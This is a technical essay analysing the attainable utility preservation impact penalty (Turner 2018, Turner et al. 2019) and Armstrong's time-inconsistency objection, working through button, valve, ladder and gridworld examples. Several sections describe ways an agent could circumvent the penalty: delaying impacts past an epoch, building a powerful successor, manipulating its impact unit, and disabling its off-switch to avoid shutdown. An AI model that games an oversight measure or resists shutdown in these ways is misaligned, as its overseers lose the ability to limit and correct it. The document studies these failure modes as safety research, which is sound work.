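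One drawback is that the total depends on how finely the designer divides the agent's behavior into actions. Suppose walking across the room raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.5 to 0.7 by the halfway point, then lowers it to 0.6. The penalty is 0.1 if the walk counts as one action, but 0.2 plus 0.1, or 0.3, if it counts as two. Dividing an action further can raise the total but never lower it. The impact unit remains the penalty of a single action, so the scaled total rises too. Turner saw this mainly as reassurance that the penalty would not be too lenient. In a later comment, he tentatively announced a reformulation in which the penalty seems to be the same however the actions are divided.

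### The running total and the decision rule

The score $u'_A$ includes only the penalties of actions still to come, so a penalty disappears from the agent's calculations once it has acted. Turner saw that this could let an unlucky agent press a costly button forever, and added a running total:

$$u''_A = \begin{cases} u_A & \text{if the plan contains only null actions,}\\ u'_A - \text{PastImpacts} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

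The first line exempts plans that consist only of doing nothing from the past penalties. The proof of consistency uses the second line.

The agent plans within a fixed epoch, which Turner suggests should be far longer than the time over which the designer wants it to plan, such as 100 years. If $T(t)$ is the last step of the epoch that contains step $t$, the agent chooses

$$a^*_t = \arg\max_{a_t} E_{o_t}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}} E_{o_{t+1}}\big[\cdots \max_{a_{T(t)}} E_{o_{T(t)}}[u''_A]\cdots\big]\Big].$$

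This has the same form as the attainable utility calculation, but the agent now chooses actions for its own goal up to the end of the epoch, with all the penalties subtracted. It recalculates after every step, while the epoch's last step stays fixed. The running total resets to zero when a new epoch begins.

The formula allows each future action to depend on what the agent has observed by then, so the agent is choosing among contingent policies. However, Turner defines the penalty and states his theorem for fixed sequences of actions.

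### Ways around the penalty

One LessWrong commenter asked whether the agent would want to modify itself to remove the penalty and keep only its utility function. Turner's post emphasizes that the agent uses the penalized score to evaluate everything, including changes to itself, so the penalty is not an addition to what the agent "really" wants. Removing the penalty might lead to an enormous impact, which the agent's current score would penalize heavily if it measured the impact correctly.

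But the agent may still exploit gaps between what the penalty measures and what the designer meant by impact. Turner lists several tactics, including delaying an impact until after the epoch ends. A dynamically consistent agent can do this, just as it can offset, so consistency doesn't establish the first part of Turner's requirement, that the agent has no incentive to circumvent the measure. As a further safeguard, he proposes a penalty of 1.01 for any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He thought all these tactics probably include at least one such action, if the designer divides behavior into small enough actions.

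For the third part of his requirement, Turner argues that creating a powerful successor is about as impactful as being one, because the penalty measures changes in what the agent can achieve, regardless of who is responsible for them. A reader responded with a possible exception. Suppose there are only three goals, A, B and R. The agent's own goal is R, which has almost no weight in the penalty because calculating it takes a very long program. The agent can already achieve A and has no control over B. It then builds a very powerful helper that pursues R but would switch to A if the agent asked. The agent's ability to achieve A and B hardly changes, so the penalty for building the helper is almost zero. The objection depends on the weights, and Turner expected most complicated goals to share enough needs with simple ones that any real gain in power would change the agent's ability to achieve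 both kinds.

### Theorem 4

Turner's fourth theorem deals with the remaining part, that the agent expects to evaluate outcomes later as it does now. Suppose the impact unit stays constant. Then for any plan $(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n})$ and any $i$ from 0 to $n$,

$$E_{\text{action}}[u''_A(h_{1:t+n}\mid t'=t+i)] = E_{\text{action}}[u''_A(h_{1:t+n}\mid t'=t)].$$

The time of evaluation is $t'$, the history up to the end of the plan is $h_{1:t+n}$, and the subscript means that the agent follows the plan. The right side is the value the agent gives the plan before starting it, and the left side is the value it expects to give the same plan after $i$ of its steps. This is plan-value consistency for fixed plans.

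As before, $c_k$ is the scaled penalty of the action at step $t+k$. Turner assumes that PastImpacts is zero at time $t$. This loses no generality as long as the agent counts the running total at both times, because an earlier total of 0.3 would lower both sides by 0.3. By time $t+i$, the first $i$ penalties are in the past, so the sum on the left starts at $i$ and the running total appears separately. The theorem becomes

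$$E\Big[u_A - \sum_{k=i}^{n}c_k - \text{PastImpacts}\Big] = E\Big[u_A - \sum_{k=0}^{n}c_k\Big].$$

This line already assumes that the impact unit is constant. If the unit halved between the two evaluations, every remaining penalty on the left would be twice its counterpart on the right. Turner discusses a changing unit separately from the proof. The line also assumes that the agent counts the running total at time $t+i$, so at least one of the remaining actions must be active.

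The next step replaces the running total with what the agent expects it to be:

$$E[\text{PastImpacts}] = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{i-1}c_k\Big].$$

Turner treats this as true by definition and gives no separate formula for PastImpacts. For the equation to hold, the agent has to record each scaled penalty as it was estimated at the time of acting, and not recalculate it with hindsight. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower an attainable utility by 0.2. The formula takes the absolute value of the expected change, which is zero, so the penalty is zero. Afterward the agent knows which way the utility changed, and a recalculated penalty would be 0.2 in either case (before weighting and scaling). The agent could foresee this increase, so it would expect its value for the plan to fall.

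With the substitution, the first $i$ penalties appear on both sides and cancel:

$$E\Big[u_A - \sum_{k=i}^{n}c_k\Big] = E\Big[u_A - \sum_{k=i}^{n}c_k\Big].$$

The two sides now differ only in the beliefs they use. The left side averages the values the agent will calculate from what it knows at time $t+i$, while the right side uses what it knows at time $t$. Turner's last step is that the agent never expects to update its model in any particular direction, which is the law of iterated expectations. The law applies because $u_A$ scores the whole history and each penalty depends only on the action and the history before it, so the quantity inside the brackets is the same at both times.

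The result holds in the paint example for the plan of knocking over the bucket and then entering the closet. The first action carries a scaled penalty of 1/2, as before. Once the square has paint on it, entering the closet removes only the option of staying outside, so its penalty is 1/2 instead of the earlier 1. At the start, the plan is worth 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. After painting, the agent subtracts 1/2 for entering the closet and 1/2 for PastImpacts, so the plan is still worth 0. The theorem also covers plans the agent wouldn't choose, such as this one, which is worse than painting and then stopping.

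When the agent is uncertain, the argument also uses the law of iterated expectations. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the bucket is full, and will find out by knocking it over. Knocking it over lowers the attainable utility of an unpainted square from 1 to 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8/4 = 0.2, or 0.4 after scaling. Entering the closet adds a penalty of 0.5 whether or not there was paint. The plan's value at the start is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The value becomes 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 if the bucket turns out to be full, and 0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 if it is empty. The average of these, weighted by probability, is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, the same as the value at the start.

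### From plan values to choices

The theorem compares averages for fixed plans, which is weaker than what Turner says he wants. Informally, he wants the agent to expect its future self to make the choices it would make now. More precisely, after every history, the expected utility that the later agent computes for an action should equal what the present agent computes for that action conditional on the same history. An agent can keep the average value of every fixed plan constant and still reverse its ranking once it makes an observation, as with the radio in the kitchen.

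Under the theorem's assumptions, Turner's agent meets the stronger condition when it compares active plans. If the agent updates by conditioning, then after any history it considered possible, it has the same beliefs that it would have had earlier on supposing that history. It also uses the same utility function and calculates the same remaining penalties. The recorded past penalties cancel in the comparison, so the order of the active plans doesn't change.

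Turner's example of an agent with a mistaken forecast shows how this works when beliefs change sharply. The agent is in the leftmost of three squares and wants to stay there. The penalty gives equal weight to three goals, one for being in each square. A human may shut the agent off, but needs one turn to take out the switch before pressing it. The agent thinks the chance of shutdown is only 0.1 percent. Disabling the switch would preserve its abilities in that unlikely case, so the scaled penalty for doing so is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The gain in expected utility is only 0.001, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

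Then the human takes out the switch, and the agent becomes nearly certain that it will be shut off. If it does nothing, all three attainable utilities will drop to zero, whereas disabling the switch would keep them at 1. By Turner's figure, the scaled penalty for disabling it rises to about 1.9. The most the agent could gain is 1, so it still does nothing and lets the human shut it off. The penalty has grown almost a thousandfold, but the agent could have calculated at the start what the penalty would be if the human reached for the switch, and it would already have preferred to do nothing in that case.

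## The 2018 proof examined: past impacts, scaling and the planning horizon

Turner's proof covers an agent that subtracts its past impacts at every evaluation, uses a constant impact unit and plans up to a fixed date. His full proposal departs from all three conditions. The agent does not subtract past impacts when it evaluates plans that consist only of doing nothing, it recalculates the impact unit at every step, and it starts a new epoch when the old one ends.

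### The exemption for doing nothing

An invented example with a button shows what the exemption can do. Pressing the button once gives a utility of 0.5, and pressing it twice gives 0.6. Each press carries a scaled penalty of 0.08. The agent has two steps and evaluates its plans before and after the first press.

| Plan | Value before the first press | Value after the first press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, press | 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44 | 0.6 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.44 |
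| Press, stop | 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 | 0.50 |

The agent first plans to press twice. After the first press, PastImpacts is 0.08, and the agent subtracts it from the value of pressing again. Stopping is now a plan of only doing nothing, so the agent scores it at the full 0.5. It therefore stops, although it has learned nothing new. Plan-value consistency fails for "press, stop", and ranking consistency fails too. The agent therefore also fails Turner's stronger, informal standard, although it meets that standard when it compares only active plans.

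If the agent foresaw the reversal, it would give up to 0.02 at the start to remove the option of stopping. But Turner's decision rule makes the agent naive in Strotz's sense. The agent assumes that its later self will maximize the score as calculated now, with the first penalty counted against both options.

More generally, suppose a further action would add utility $\Delta u$ and a penalty of $c$, and the agent will have past impacts of $P$ when the time comes to act. Beforehand, it favors the action if $\Delta u > c$, but at that time it favors the action only if $\Delta u > c + P$. Because $P$ contains every penalty since the epoch began, including those from unrelated jobs, reversals become more likely as the agent gets more done.

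The agent can even end up with a result that it rated below doing nothing. Suppose one press gives a utility of 0.05 and two give 0.2, with the same penalties. At the start, pressing twice is worth 0.04 and pressing once is worth −0.03, so the agent begins. After one press, finishing is still worth 0.04, but stopping is now worth 0.05, so the agent stops.

These reversals always lead the agent to do less, which is safer for a low-impact agent than doing more. They are also less dangerous than they would be for most agents, because Turner's penalty for each action already assumes that the agent does nothing afterward.

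### Which actions count

A literal reading of the exemption can save the theorem, but it leaves PastImpacts unable to deter the agent from anything. The exemption applies if all of the actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+n}$ are null. In the theorem, $a_t$ is the first action of the plan, and the agent evaluates the plan again $i$ steps later. If $t$ still refers to the start of the plan at that point, a single press makes the whole plan active permanently. Stopping after one press is then worth 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, as it was at the start, so the equality holds and the agent presses twice as planned. However, PastImpacts now lowers the value of both options by the same amount, so it cancels, as any plain past sum does.

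Turner's other formulas suggest a different reading, in which the starting point moves to the current step. In the decision rule, $t$ is the current step. In the proof, the sum of penalties at the later evaluation starts with the action at step $t+i$. If it still started at step $t$, the agent would subtract the earlier penalties twice, once in the sum and once in PastImpacts. If the starting point also moves in the exemption, the exemption depends only on the remaining actions, and the theorem fails for every plan in which the agent incurs a penalty and later does nothing until the end.

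That group probably includes most of the plans that the agent would choose, since an epoch may last 100 years. It includes the plan in Turner's paint example, where the agent knocks over the bucket and then does nothing. The agent values this plan at 1/2 at the start, but once the paint is on the floor, it values doing nothing at 1. The agent keeps to its plan, because it wanted to stop anyway, but the plan's value has doubled, and the agent could have foreseen this. The theorem still holds for plans whose last action is active, such as painting and then entering the closet.

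### The unlucky button

The exemption is meant to stop an unlucky agent from repeatedly pressing a penalized button. In Turner's example, the agent expects a press to bring a utility of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. Without PastImpacts, it would never choose a fixed plan with more than five presses, because the penalties would use up the gain. But it may still keep pressing indefinitely if every press fails.

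Suppose each press has an even chance of working, and success is worth 1. With PastImpacts and the exemption, one more press after $k$ failures is worth

$$0.5 - 0.1 - 0.1k = 0.4 - 0.1k,$$

compared with 0 for stopping. An agent that considers one press at a time is indifferent after four failures and stops after five at the latest. If it can also plan to keep pressing until the button works, and has plenty of time, that policy is worth nearly 0.8 − 0.1*k*, so the agent gives up after eight failures.

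However, the agent that presses forever is not dynamically inconsistent. At the start, it can work out what it should do if the first eight presses fail. The eight penalties would then be the same whether it pressed again or stopped, and another press would have an expected gain of 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1. Its best contingent policy is therefore to press until the button works, however long that takes, and the unlucky agent follows this policy. The exemption stops it only by making it abandon a policy that its own earlier score gave it good reason to adopt.

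Turner remarks that the unlucky agent would also stop once its model of the world had changed enough. Suppose it initially gives a 10 percent probability to the button being broken. After five failures, that probability is about 78 percent, and the chance that the next press works is 11 percent, just enough to justify the penalty. After six failures, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and the agent stops. This is an ordinary response to evidence, and the agent could have planned it from the outset. PastImpacts matters most when the agent's model is too rigid for the agent to learn that the button is broken.

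The exemption also gives the agent a firm impact budget. Past penalties count against every active plan but not against doing nothing, so the agent never chooses an action that would bring its recorded total for the epoch above 1, which corresponds to $N$ impact units. *Towards a New Impact Measure* presents such a budget as provable. But if past impacts cancel when plans are compared, the agent limits only the penalties it still expects to incur, and the total over an epoch can grow without limit.

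A designer who wants both the budget and consistency could subtract past impacts from every plan and forbid any history in which the total exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.4, the agent would plan from the start to press until the button works or it has pressed four times. This agent has to remember its total, but its later choices never conflict with its earlier plans. Unlike Turner's agent, it may do a follow-up job with a small net gain if the job fits within the limit.

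Readers of the post also raised more general doubts about repairing the measure piece by piece. One thought Turner credited himself with properties too readily, since details that seem to need only minor fixes often hide real problems. Turner called this fair but said that, in his experience, the repairs had been easy to find. Another reader said a long exchange with Turner had followed a pattern in which the reader found one part of the proposal strange and Turner answered that another part addressed it. This reader wanted an argument that covered all possible cases, because failing to think of a bad scenario is weak evidence that none exists.

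### A changing impact unit

The theorem also assumes that the impact unit stays constant. In the full proposal, the agent re-estimates the unit at every step and uses the smallest nonzero estimate so far. Turner wants the unit to be at most the impact of making a paperclip, so he prefers to underestimate it. The running minimum can never increase, and when it falls, every remaining penalty rises.

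Suppose the unit is 0.5, and the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The budget $N$ is 1, and the agent is considering an action with a raw penalty of 0.1 for the next step. At the current unit, the scaled penalty is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the next estimate is 0.4, the scaled penalty rises to 0.25. If it is 0.6, the minimum stays at 0.5 and the scaled penalty at 0.2. The average is 0.225, so an agent that used the current unit in its first evaluation could expect the penalty to rise by 0.025.

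This can change what the agent does. If the action has a utility of 0.21, the agent initially plans to take it regardless of the next estimate, for a net gain of 0.01. If the estimate is then 0.4, the action has a net value of −0.04 and the agent drops it.

Turner discusses this case after the proof and argues that the agent remains consistent because it scales each future step by the updated unit for that step. On this account, the first evaluation already uses the 0.225. The agent then plans to act only if the unit stays at 0.5, a plan worth 0.005 on average, and later follows that plan. The argument works, but only if the formula for the agent's score changes. The formula divides every penalty by the same impact unit. It must instead divide each penalty by the unit for its own step, and the agent must keep past penalties at the scale that applied when it acted.

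Turner also appeals to the fact that the agent never expects its model to change in any particular direction, but this would not be enough by itself. In the example, the estimates average 0.5, as the law of iterated expectations requires, but the running minimum averages 0.45. Even without the minimum, dividing by an uncertain number causes drift, because the scaled penalty would be 0.25 or about 0.167, which averages about 0.208 instead of 0.2. The law rules out drift only if the agent applies it to the scaled penalty that it will actually subtract.

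An agent that anticipates its future unit also has an incentive to influence it. In the example, the agent would raise its expected gain from 0.005 to 0.01 by guaranteeing a high next estimate. Turner's penalty of 1.01 for actions that the agent expects to increase the unit is meant to prevent such manipulation. But an action that keeps the unit from falling doesn't raise it above its present value, so the rule covers this case only if it measures increases against what the unit would otherwise have been.

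A single very low estimate can also disable the agent for good. Suppose a false alarm makes the agent 99 percent sure that somebody is about to shut it off, whatever it does. Its attainable utilities all shrink to about a hundredth of their usual size, and the estimated impact of making a paperclip falls by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.005. After the alarm passes, the agent still divides penalties by this minimum, so an action with a raw penalty of 0.1 has a scaled penalty of 20 and the agent never takes it. The agent is still consistent if it took account of this possibility from the start. Turner's rule for an estimate of exactly zero is milder, because the agent leaves the zero out of the minimum. It applies a penalty of 1.01 to every action while the estimate is zero, but can resume work later if nobody has taken it offline.

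The designer can also change the scale. Turner advises starting with a small $N$ and raising it slowly. A commenter objected that an agent with bad goals would then do nothing until it was too late, because waiting would get it a larger budget. Turner replied that the agent grades its future plans by its present $N$, and that agents with different budgets in effect have different objectives.

This reply means that raising $N$ changes the agent's preferences. Suppose a job has a utility of 0.5 and a scaled penalty of 0.6 when $N$ is 1, for a value of −0.1. When $N$ is 2, the penalty is 0.3 and the job is worth 0.2. Judged by its present score, the agent with the smaller budget has no reason to want the larger one, and if it foresaw that it would then take the job, it would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to prevent that. Turner's agent doesn't foresee this, because it assumes that its later self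 will use its present score. This naivety lets the designer raise the budget without giving the agent a reason to resist.

### Averaging before comparing

Turner's penalty takes the absolute value of an average change, so opposite changes can cancel before the agent counts them. This affects the agent's choices when it can learn something before acting.

Suppose a robot gains a utility of 0.15 by opening a valve. Opening it is equally likely to raise or lower the attainable utility for the goal of a warm room by 0.2, depending on which pipe the valve belongs to. For simplicity, the penalty covers only this goal, and scaling doesn't change the numbers. If the robot opens the valve without checking the pipe, the average change is zero, so there is no penalty and the action is worth 0.15. But if it first reads a label on the pipe, it knows which change to expect. The penalty is then 0.2 in either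 case, so opening the valve is worth −0.05 and the robot leaves it shut.

Whether the robot is inconsistent depends on how it evaluates the plan "read the label, then open the valve" before reading the label. If it averages over both possible labels before taking the absolute value, it expects no penalty and values the plan at 0.15. After reading either label, it values the plan at −0.05 and drops it. If it calculates the penalty for each label and then averages, it values the plan at −0.05 from the start. Turner's definition requires the second method, since it calculates the penalty of an action from a given history, and the label is part of that history by the time the robot acts. The proof therefore holds, but a robot would be inconsistent if it used a simplified penalty that calculated all of a plan's penalties from one average forecast.

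In symbols, let $X$ be the change in an attainable utility and $o$ what the agent will observe before it acts. Then

$$E\big[\,|E[X \mid o]|\,\big] \ge |E[X]|.$$

So observing something before acting can raise the expected penalty of an action but can't lower it. The robot in the example would rather not know which pipe it is dealing with, and would give up as much as 0.15 to have somebody cover the label. Even after reading the label, it would still judge that reading it leads to a worse score. As with the broom in the kitchen, the agent wants a restriction even though its ranking never changes.

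Because of the cancellation, the robot can also be penalized for repairing damage that it was not penalized for causing. If it opens the valve without checking and the room starts to cool, it incurs no penalty. Closing the valve would then raise the attainable utility for a warm room by a known 0.2 and carry the full penalty.

Taking the absolute value first would avoid this, but it raises another problem. Suppose there is an even chance of a power cut that would reduce some attainable utility from 1 to 0, whatever the agent does. If the agent simulates the two branches independently, then half of the time the power will fail in exactly one of them, so even a harmless action has an average penalty of 0.5. Preventing this requires the power to fail in both branches or in neither, and so requires a model of what would have happened to the power if the agent had acted differently. Turner lists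 the measure's heavy reliance on such counterfactuals among its flaws.

### One penalty for the whole plan

The total penalty grows when the designer divides an action more finely, though some readers thought it should stay the same. Turner mentions that penalizing only the difference between the completed plan and doing nothing would come closer to a constant total, but he rejects this method as dynamically inconsistent. In the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent plans to put the vase back and then abandons that plan. The same flaw can let an agent keep abilities it had planned to give up.

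Suppose a robot borrows a ladder to change a light bulb, with the same numbers as in the vase example. Changing the bulb is worth 0.3 and has no impact of its own, while having the ladder changes the robot's attainable utilities by 0.2 after scaling. If one penalty covers the whole plan, the robot plans to return the ladder. But once the bulb is in place, the comparison starts again, so returning the ladder carries a penalty and keeping it carries none. The robot therefore keeps the ladder and is not penalized for having gained it.

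With separate penalties for each action, the robot plans from the beginning to keep the ladder, because returning it would add a second penalty. This plan is consistent, but most people would prefer a robot that returned the ladder. A robot that always compared the whole plan with its original situation would return it, but would also put the vase back on the belt. In both cases the robot reverses a change it made, and it can't use the size of the impact to tell the helpful reversal from the harmful one.

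Turner acknowledges a version of this problem, which he credits to the LessWrong user cousin_it. Some plans have little impact overall but a large impact in their early stages, and an agent with his penalty can carry them out only in a contorted way. He leaves open whether another formula could avoid this and still be safe if someone shut the agent off mid-plan.

An agent can be consistent even if its penalty's baseline restarts at every step, as the baseline in Turner's own penalty does. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) considered whether the restarts explained the inconsistency he had found in impact penalties, but traced it instead to the penalty's optimization over the agent's possible policies.

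### A horizon that moves

Turner's agent plans up to the last step of the epoch, so it looks 100 years ahead at the start and only one year ahead near the end. Turner writes that looking the same distance ahead at every step, which might seem more natural, appears to be dynamically inconsistent, though he gives no example.

In an invented example, a robot has enough paint for one job. It can paint a fence on day 2, a wall on day 3 or a roof on day 4. After penalties, these jobs are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The robot knows all this on day 1, but its score covers only the current day and the next, so it plans to paint the fence. On day 2, the wall comes within its horizon, and it saves the paint for that instead. On day 3, it saves the paint again, this time for the roof. If there were always a slightly better job one day further on, it would never paint anything.

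On day 1, the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to bind itself to painting the fence, because the wall and the roof don't count in its score that day. The robot discounts by delay, giving full weight to anything at most one day away and none to anything later, so the relative weights of two dates change as they approach. With a fixed last day, each day's weight stays the same at every evaluation. A robot that planned up to day 4 would decide at the start to paint the roof and would never change that plan.

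Turner also considered making the epoch endless, which would remove the need for a last step. He worried that the long-term impact of making a paperclip would then probably shrink to zero, since almost nothing may remain of the paperclip's effect if the agent waits long enough. With an impact unit of zero, the agent would penalize every action by 1.01 and stop acting.

### When a new epoch begins

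At the end of an epoch, PastImpacts returns to zero. If the agent evaluated a single plan across this boundary, the theorem would fail, because the earlier penalties would disappear from the total. Turner argues that the agent never considers actions outside the current epoch, and gains nothing by incurring penalties now to influence them. It has no earlier ranking of those actions to reverse, so it is consistent across epochs only in the sense that it was indifferent before. An observer who cares about both epochs may still see it refuse a job on the last day of one and do the same job on the first day of the next, because its budget has reset.

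The reset can also undo the effect of the exemption. In the first button example, suppose a new epoch begins between the two presses, and the score still counts the press before the boundary. With the old penalty gone, pressing again is worth 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 and stopping is worth 0.5, so the agent presses again. Without the reset, it would have stopped. The agent now ranks the two options as it would have before the first press if it had planned across the boundary. However, the budget applies only within each epoch, so an agent that lasts for ten epochs can have ten times the total impact.

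Turner was more concerned about what happens as the end of an epoch approaches. The long-term penalty compares the two branches after the agent has waited until the end of its plan. As the epoch runs out, the agent has less time to wait, so the penalty captures less of the long-term impact, and the agent may have a reason to postpone actions with delayed effects.

For instance, suppose a repair job leaves a small leak that will flood the basement after ten steps unless somebody turns off a tap. If the robot does the job with fifty steps left, the simulated waiting includes the flood, so the attainable utility for a dry basement falls from 1 to 0 and the robot incurs a penalty. If it does the job with five steps left, the basement is still dry at the end of the waiting and the robot could still turn off the tap, so the attainable utility stays at 1 and there is no penalty. The penalty that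 Turner measures immediately after the action doesn't account for the flood either, because the robot could still turn off the tap then.

The robot therefore plans from the beginning to do the job in the last few steps, and this plan is consistent. In the next epoch, the basement will flood if the robot does nothing, so letting it flood carries no penalty. Turning off the tap is penalized because it would change whether the basement can stay dry.

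Turner considers one response in which the people in charge commit in advance to shutting off any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts to act. Waiting until the last moment would then raise the chance of a shutdown, and the agent's penalty discourages it from changing that chance. Turner listed how far to trust this reasoning as an open question.

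## 2019 to 2026: Agents that would pay to restrict their own options

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) builds the penalty into the reward for each action, so the agent needs no record of its past impacts. This version of attainable utility preservation has no running total, epoch or shrinking impact unit, so it avoids the difficulties they create in the 2018 proposal. Such an agent normally sticks to its plans, but in July 2020 Armstrong argued that it may give up reward to remove some of its own options.

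### A penalty on each state and action

The setting is a Markov decision process. In place of the 2018 sum over all computable goals, the designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$. The attainable utility $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted total of $R_i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did whatever was best for $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the null action, the penalty is

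$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

and the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the scale can be the sum of the attainable utilities after the null action. Suppose two auxiliary rewards have attainable utilities of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 9 and 7 if it acts. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 and the scale is 16, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.08. In most of the paper's small grid environments, reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives $1-\lambda$ overall and never finishes the task if $\lambda$ is above 1.

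The auxiliary reward functions in these experiments assigned a random number to each state and were unrelated to the side effects the designers wanted to prevent. Even so, five of them were enough to make the agent cautious.

Because the reward depends only on the state and the action, the value of a state under the best behavior satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)+\gamma\,E[V(s')]\Big\},$$

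where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Neither the date nor the agent's history appears in this equation. When the agent reaches $s'$, it solves the same problem that it solved for $s'$ in advance and gets the same answer. Penalties already incurred drop out, as in any plain sum, and exponential discounting keeps the relative weights of later dates fixed. The agent therefore has ranking consistency. The value of its plan does change along the way, as earlier rewards leave the sum and later ones get closer, but this doesn't alter the order of the remaining options.

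The simplification also removes the impact budget. Because nothing accumulates, the unlucky agent from the 2018 post would keep pressing its button as long as one more press seemed worth its penalty.

The agent's reward changes while it is learning, because the penalty depends on its current estimates of the attainable utilities, which Q-learning updates after every step. Turner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and enough exploration, the penalty converges, followed by the reward and the agent's value estimates for its own task. Until then, the agent may change its plans, but only because of what it has learned.

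### Three baselines

The null action in the penalty is one of several possible baselines. Krakovna and colleagues write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state at time $t$ if the agent had acted as it did up to time $k$ and done nothing since. In this notation, the initial-state baseline is $s_0$, the inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, and the stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the latest action, is $s_t^{(t-1)}$.

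Turner and colleagues compared the three in gridworlds, using agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. In one gridworld a conveyor belt carries a vase toward destruction, in another a pallet is on its way to a human, and in a third the agent can disable its own off-switch.

| Baseline | Puts the rescued vase back | Stops the pallet | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | No | Yes | Yes |
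| Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

The inaction baseline also complicates planning, because $s_t^{(0)}$ changes with time even if the agent's surroundings don't. The state therefore has to include a clock, for the same reason it had to include the accumulated impact when the penalty was the square of the total.

The stepwise baseline did best here, but *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted on LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), describes a drawback. An agent that opens the front door to go to the store has no reason to close it, because the door would now stay open by default. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to undo the task. Krakovna suggested rewarding the agent only while the task remains done, so that undoing it would reduce the agent's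 reward.

Delayed effects also cause problems. Suppose that somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and that the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch now, its attainable utility is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 when $\gamma$ is 0.996. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its attainable utility is 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. Turner and colleagues therefore have the agent do nothing for further steps in both branches before comparing them. The agent is then shut down in the branch where it didn't disable the switch, so the penalty is large.

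The figure of 249 depends on an action that the agent may not intend to take. Armstrong's objection starts from this feature of the penalty. He explained the objection in his own post and linked to it in a comment on Vika's.

### The red button and the blue button

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices (the commitment test). He excludes cases from game theory, such as Kydland and Prescott's government, where binding oneself changes what other people do.

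In his example, a robot on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It receives a reward of $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, which gives $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. When the robot is $n$ steps from the red button, the attainable utility is $p\gamma^n$, so moving from distance $n$ to distance $m$ incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n-\gamma^m|$.

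The short route to the blue button takes eight steps. Along it, the distance to the red button falls from seven steps to three and then rises to seven again, as it would in a straight corridor with the red button three squares south of the midpoint. In the penalties for the first four steps, most terms cancel:

$$(\gamma^6-\gamma^7)+(\gamma^5-\gamma^6)+(\gamma^4-\gamma^5)+(\gamma^3-\gamma^4)=\gamma^3-\gamma^7.$$

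The other four steps add the same amount, so the short route is worth $r\gamma^8-2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$. The long route takes 46 steps. It leads the robot out to 30 steps from the red button and back to seven, so it is worth $r\gamma^{46}-2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a number of turns, and that doing so takes no time. The fastest way to the red button is then to walk to the square above it, wait for the block to end, and go south. With a block of twelve turns, this takes 12 + 3 = 15 turns instead of seven, so the robot incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{15})$ for blocking itself. After that, it can take the short route without any further penalty, because walking along the corridor no longer changes how soon it could reach the red button. (Twelve turns is the shortest block that covers the whole walk.)

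With $\gamma$ = 0.9, $r$ = 2 and $p$ = 1, the options compare as follows.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.360 |
| Long route | 0.016 | 0.872 | −0.856 |
| Block the move south, then take the short route | 0.861 | 0.272 | 0.589 |

The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.229 for the chance to block itself. In general, the twelve-turn block saves

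$$p\,\gamma^3(1-\gamma^4)^2(2+\gamma^4),$$

which is positive for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

Armstrong presents the long route as a way to get less reward for a smaller penalty, but its penalty is smaller only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.84. At those values of $\gamma$, a reward 46 steps away is worth less than a thousandth of $r$, so the robot would do better to stay in place. The long route is never the best plan, but the argument doesn't need it.

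The block can also change whether the robot acts at all. If $r$ is 1 instead of 2, the short route is worth −0.071, so the robot stays where it is. Being able to block itself raises the value of the same route to 0.158, so the robot takes it.

Armstrong discounts the reward but not the penalties, which could produce inconsistency by itself, because the reward would weigh more against the penalties as the robot got closer to it. But the robot would still block itself if one also discounts the penalties and divides each by the scale, as the 2019 reward does. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, the penalties on the short route then total 0.608, while the penalty for blocking is 0.570 (both multiplied by $\lambda$), a smaller difference than in Armstrong's version.

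### Giving up moves it would never make

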